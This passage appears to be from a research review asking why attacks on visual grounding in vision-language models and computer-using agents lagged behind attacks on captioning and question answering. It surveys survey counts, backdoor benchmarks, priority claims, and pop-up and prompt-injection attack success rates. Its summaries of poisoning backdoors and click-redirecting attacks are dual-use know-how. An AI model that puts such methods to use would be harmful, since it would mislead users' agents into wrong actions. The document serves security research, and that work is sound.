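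The datasets that attackers use are a better guide. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, and *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025) each list the datasets common in this research:

| Type of dataset | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1 | 1 |
| General photographs and captions | 2 | 3 |
| Questions and conversations about images | 4 | 2 |
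| Text instructions | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful requests and other safety tests | 5 | 6 |
| Grounding | 0 | 0 |

Attackers already had the photographs they needed, because both lists include COCO and Flickr30k, which supply the images for RefCOCO and Flickr30k Entities. But they rarely used the phrases and boxes that RefCOCO and Flickr30k Entities add to those images.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) provides a more systematic count, summarising 65 peer-reviewed studies. Of these, 20 concern causing wrong outputs, 21 bypassing safety rules, 14 controlling the model's behaviour and 11 poisoning its training, with one study in two groups. In the survey's summary of results, three entries mention captions and one names question-answering datasets, but none mentions a bounding box. This undercounts every task, because most entries give only a success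 rate, such as "up to 93.5%" for VLATTACK, without naming the task. The survey also excludes detection systems without a language model at their core, so it would probably leave out attacks on Grounding DINO.

Research on backdoors has the same gap. The introduction to *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark, lists visual grounding with captioning and question answering as tasks on which models have progressed quickly. The benchmark measures accuracy only on captioning and question answering, although one of its two models, Qwen2.5-VL, can output bounding boxes. None of the ten earlier backdoors it summarises targets a location. The two backdoors for vision-language models in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* likewise concern generated text.

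Results on these tasks may not predict results on grounding. In BackdoorVLM's tests, with about 1% of the training data poisoned, a small patch never made LLaVA give the refusal the attacker had chosen, while a pattern blended into the whole image did so 97.3% of the time. In VisualTrap's attack on grounding, however, a small patch attracted about 94% of clicks. VisualTrap poisoned ten times as large a share of its data, which could explain the difference, but testing that explanation would require a benchmark that includes grounding.

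In 2026, attack papers commonly include grounding as an extra test, but they often run it on an old model. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) and *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) both use ALBEF, a model from 2021, to make images that disrupt image-text retrieval. Both then test these images on a version of ALBEF trained for grounding, which only ranks boxes that a detector supplies.

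Tests on newer models tend to use tasks other than grounding. The first of these two papers tests large vision-language models with yes-or-no questions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) includes a grounding test but uses captioning for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. *DarkLLM* (2026) also uses captioning for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Grounding results are therefore increasing faster than knowledge of whether an attacker can change the coordinates a current model writes.

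### Claims to be first

Researchers who attack grounding models have noted how little work preceded theirs. In May 2024, Gao and colleagues wrote that the robustness of grounding in multimodal language models "remains unexplored", and that earlier attacks had focused on captioning and question answering. In April 2025, Zhao, Chen and Wang still saw "relatively little research on visual grounding tasks" and cited only Gao and colleagues as an example. Li and colleagues, who developed the IAG backdoor, called the robustness of such systems "largely untested". Researchers presenting a new attack have a reason to understate earlier work, but the survey tables support their claims.

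Gao and colleagues claim to be the first to reveal the threat to grounding in multimodal large language models. The claim holds if that term excludes smaller vision-language models, as it usually does. Other researchers had tested attacks on grounding in one of these smaller models, ALBEF, since 2022, and in 2023 VLATTACK targeted two others, OFA and UniTAB, which output bounding boxes as tokens.

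Two months before Gao and colleagues, Chang and colleagues claimed to be the first to test grounding models adversarially while considering both image and text. The two claims are compatible because Chang and colleagues' tool, PEELING, changes only the phrase. Li and colleagues claim the first multi-target backdoor for grounding in vision-language models. The qualifier "multi-target" matters because VisualTrap came out in the same year.

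Without these qualifications, attacks on grounding date from 2022 at the latest. They came about five years after the 2017 attack on captioning if side tests count, and about seven if they don't.

### Seven possible explanations

Several explanations could be true at once. In this table, "documented" means that researchers state the reason or that their published choices show it. "Inference" means only that the explanation fits the dates and counts.

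| Explanation | Basis | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| General models learned to ground objects only around 2023 | Dates documented, effect inferred | Attacks soon after 2023 and none long before |
| Grounding has no fixed label to target | Documented for backdoors and defences, otherwise inference | Late attacks on other tasks without fixed labels |
| Datasets and code existed for other tasks | Documented in part | New papers that repeat earlier set-ups |
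| Attacks on detectors and encoders seemed to cover grounding | Inference | Grounding used as a side test |
| Jailbreaks, prompt injection and pop-ups drew the attention | Popularity documented, effect inferred | Agent studies that mostly use these methods |
| Strong attacks need the model's weights and transfer poorly | Requirement documented, effect inferred | Fewer studies of any task that requires weights |
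| No known incident made the problem urgent | Inference | Papers that rely on hypothetical harm |

### New abilities and new objectives

The arrival of new models explains only why the delay ended. Gao and colleagues trace the grounding ability to 2023 models such as Kosmos-2, Shikra and MiniGPT-v2. Shikra came out in June 2023, and the attack by Gao and colleagues followed within 11 months.

Researchers attacked other abilities much sooner. LLaVA appeared in April 2023, and Yunqing Zhao and colleagues had published an attack on it by the end of May. Liu and colleagues list MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen-VL, which can both output bounding boxes, among the common targets in 2024. Attackers were already using models with grounding abilities, but mostly testing them on other tasks. The explanation also doesn't account for the years before 2023, when MAttNet, TransVG and MDETR were available.

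The lack of a fixed label does not convincingly explain the delay either. Captions have no fixed label, yet by 2017 Chen and colleagues could make models write captions that the attacker chose. Gao and colleagues' targeted attacks work in much the same way, with the coordinates of a box as the chosen text. Researchers had to think about what would count as a successful attack, but they did not need new mathematics.

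ALBEF ranks its boxes by how well the image and phrase match, so attackers did not need to define a false location. The attack in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* pushes the model's internal representation away from one that indicates a match.

The explanation is stronger for backdoors and their defences. Li and colleagues designed IAG to use a new trigger for each image because fixed triggers are poorly suited to grounding. Luo and colleagues, who developed the notification backdoor AgentRAE, make a similar point about defences that check each label in a fixed list. Such a defence might look for a hidden trigger for each of ten classes, but an agent that writes open-ended sequences of actions has no such list.

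MissClick succeeded with a better objective, which suggests that the lack of a fixed label weakened early attacks more than it delayed them.

### Habit and convenience

*VALD* (2026), which presents a defence that detects altered images, shows how the choice of task can pass from one paper to the next. It tests the defence on captioning against three attacks commonly used as baselines, and keeps the usual set-ups for a fair comparison. It uses LLaVA and MiniGPT, and notes that two of the attack papers had tested the same models. Reusing set-ups makes defences easier to compare, but it also means that later papers are likely to omit tasks the early ones did not cover.

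The paper also argues that a caption should reveal even a subtle disruption, because a good caption depends on objects, their attributes and their positions. This is doubtful for attacks on a predicted location, which usually left the caption unchanged in Zhao, Jiang and colleagues' tests of Florence-2.

The usual measures of attack success are also better suited to text. Liu and colleagues report that some researchers check whether the output contains or exactly matches the attacker's text. Others use human judges, text-similarity scores or another language model to check whether its meaning has changed. None of these methods measures distance, so researchers can't reliably use them to tell whether a click missed its target by two pixels or landed on the far side of the screen.

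Grounding already had benchmarks, including RefCOCO, which had been public since 2016. Checking an answer on RefCOCO is simpler than judging whether two captions mean the same thing. Attack researchers had no established way to use it, but they could have developed one with little effort.

Researchers may also have assumed that attacks on detectors and encoders already covered grounding. This is an inference from how the papers discussed here test their attacks, since none of them makes that argument. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses grounding as one of several tasks for testing patterns designed to work on many images. The assumption is reasonable for untargeted attacks, because Gao and colleagues' most effective one used only the vision encoder. But it fails for targeted attacks, because disturbing an image's features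 does not move the box to a place the attacker chooses.

### Competition from simpler attacks

Jailbreaks make a model ignore its safety rules, and prompt injection hides the attacker's instructions in the model's input, for example as text in an image. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* calls jailbreaks the most common attack on vision-language models. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues summarise, 35 aim to bypass safety rules or control the model's behaviour. The Ecosyste.ms list contains 23 papers on jailbreaks and one mainly about attacking grounding.

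Computer-using agents have their own versions of these attacks. Luo and colleagues divide earlier work into environmental injection, where the attacker plants instructions or interface elements in a page, and pop-up attacks, where a deceptive window lures the agent into clicking. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which pop-ups succeeded 86% of the time, and an injection attack that extracted specific personal information up to 70% of the time. Neither attack needed access to the model's weights.

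An attacker who can achieve this with an ordinary window has little reason to compute invisible noise, and a researcher can also demonstrate the danger more easily with a window. These counts are good evidence of what researchers studied, but not that the same people would otherwise have studied grounding, or that interest in jailbreaks delayed anyone who wanted to study it.

### Access to models and known incidents

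The strongest early attacks on grounding assumed that the attacker had the model's weights. Liu and colleagues warn that an attack designed for one vision-language model may fail on another, even one with a similar architecture. MissClick reports low transfer rates for targeted attacks, so this is a serious limitation for attacks on clicks. A company that keeps its agent's weights secret could reasonably have considered other attacks more urgent.

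The need for weights did not prevent research, however, because open grounding models were available throughout. It did not keep researchers away from other tasks either. Of Jain and colleagues' 65 studies, 36 assumed no access to the model's internals, 4 assumed partial access and 9 covered several levels. The preference for attacks without access may have put grounding at a disadvantage, but the remaining 16 studies, about a quarter, assumed full access.

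A lack of known incidents could also have kept interest low. The papers on attacks mostly motivate their work with hypothetical harms, such as an agent clicking a malicious link. Luo and colleagues cite a real incident, the data breach at the telecoms company Optus, but only to show that attackers can obtain the contact details needed to send someone a notification.

The scarcity of public reports is weak evidence that no attack has occurred. A user whose agent clicks the wrong button will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and investigators could hardly tell an attack from a mistake without the exact screenshot the model received. If few people keep these screenshots, public reports of attacks would be rare even if attacks were common.

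### The case that little is missing

Much of the research that seems to be missing may exist under other names. A pop-up that makes an agent press the attacker's button does the same harm as an altered screenshot that moves the click there. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that changed only one image in the screenshots given to web agents based on models such as GPT-4V and Claude. A count of papers about "grounding" would leave out this attack, along with many attacks on detectors, robots and vision encoders that can also make a system act in the wrong place.

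On this view, researchers also had their priorities right. A pop-up attack requires little computing and no access to the model's weights, and it can work on a commercial model. Slightly blurring the screenshot doesn't remove the pop-up. Defenders with limited time should address attacks that almost anyone can carry out before those that require both the model's weights and control of every pixel.

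The argument about priorities is largely sound for commercial agents on the web. It is weaker for open models, because attackers can download or poison their weights. It may also be weaker on phones, where Luo and colleagues argue that the operating system prevents attackers from adding elements to other apps' screens. They have an interest in saying so, since their own attack avoids this restriction. Still, an attacker who can't change the interface has more reason to target how the model perceives it.

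The same wrong click can need different remedies depending on its cause, a point missing from the argument about names. An agent deceived by a pop-up has usually chosen the wrong target, so checking its plan could reveal the mistake. If the attack is on grounding, the plan will look correct and only the coordinates will be wrong. Researchers would have to record the intended target and the final coordinates separately to find out how many existing agent attacks are attacks on grounding.
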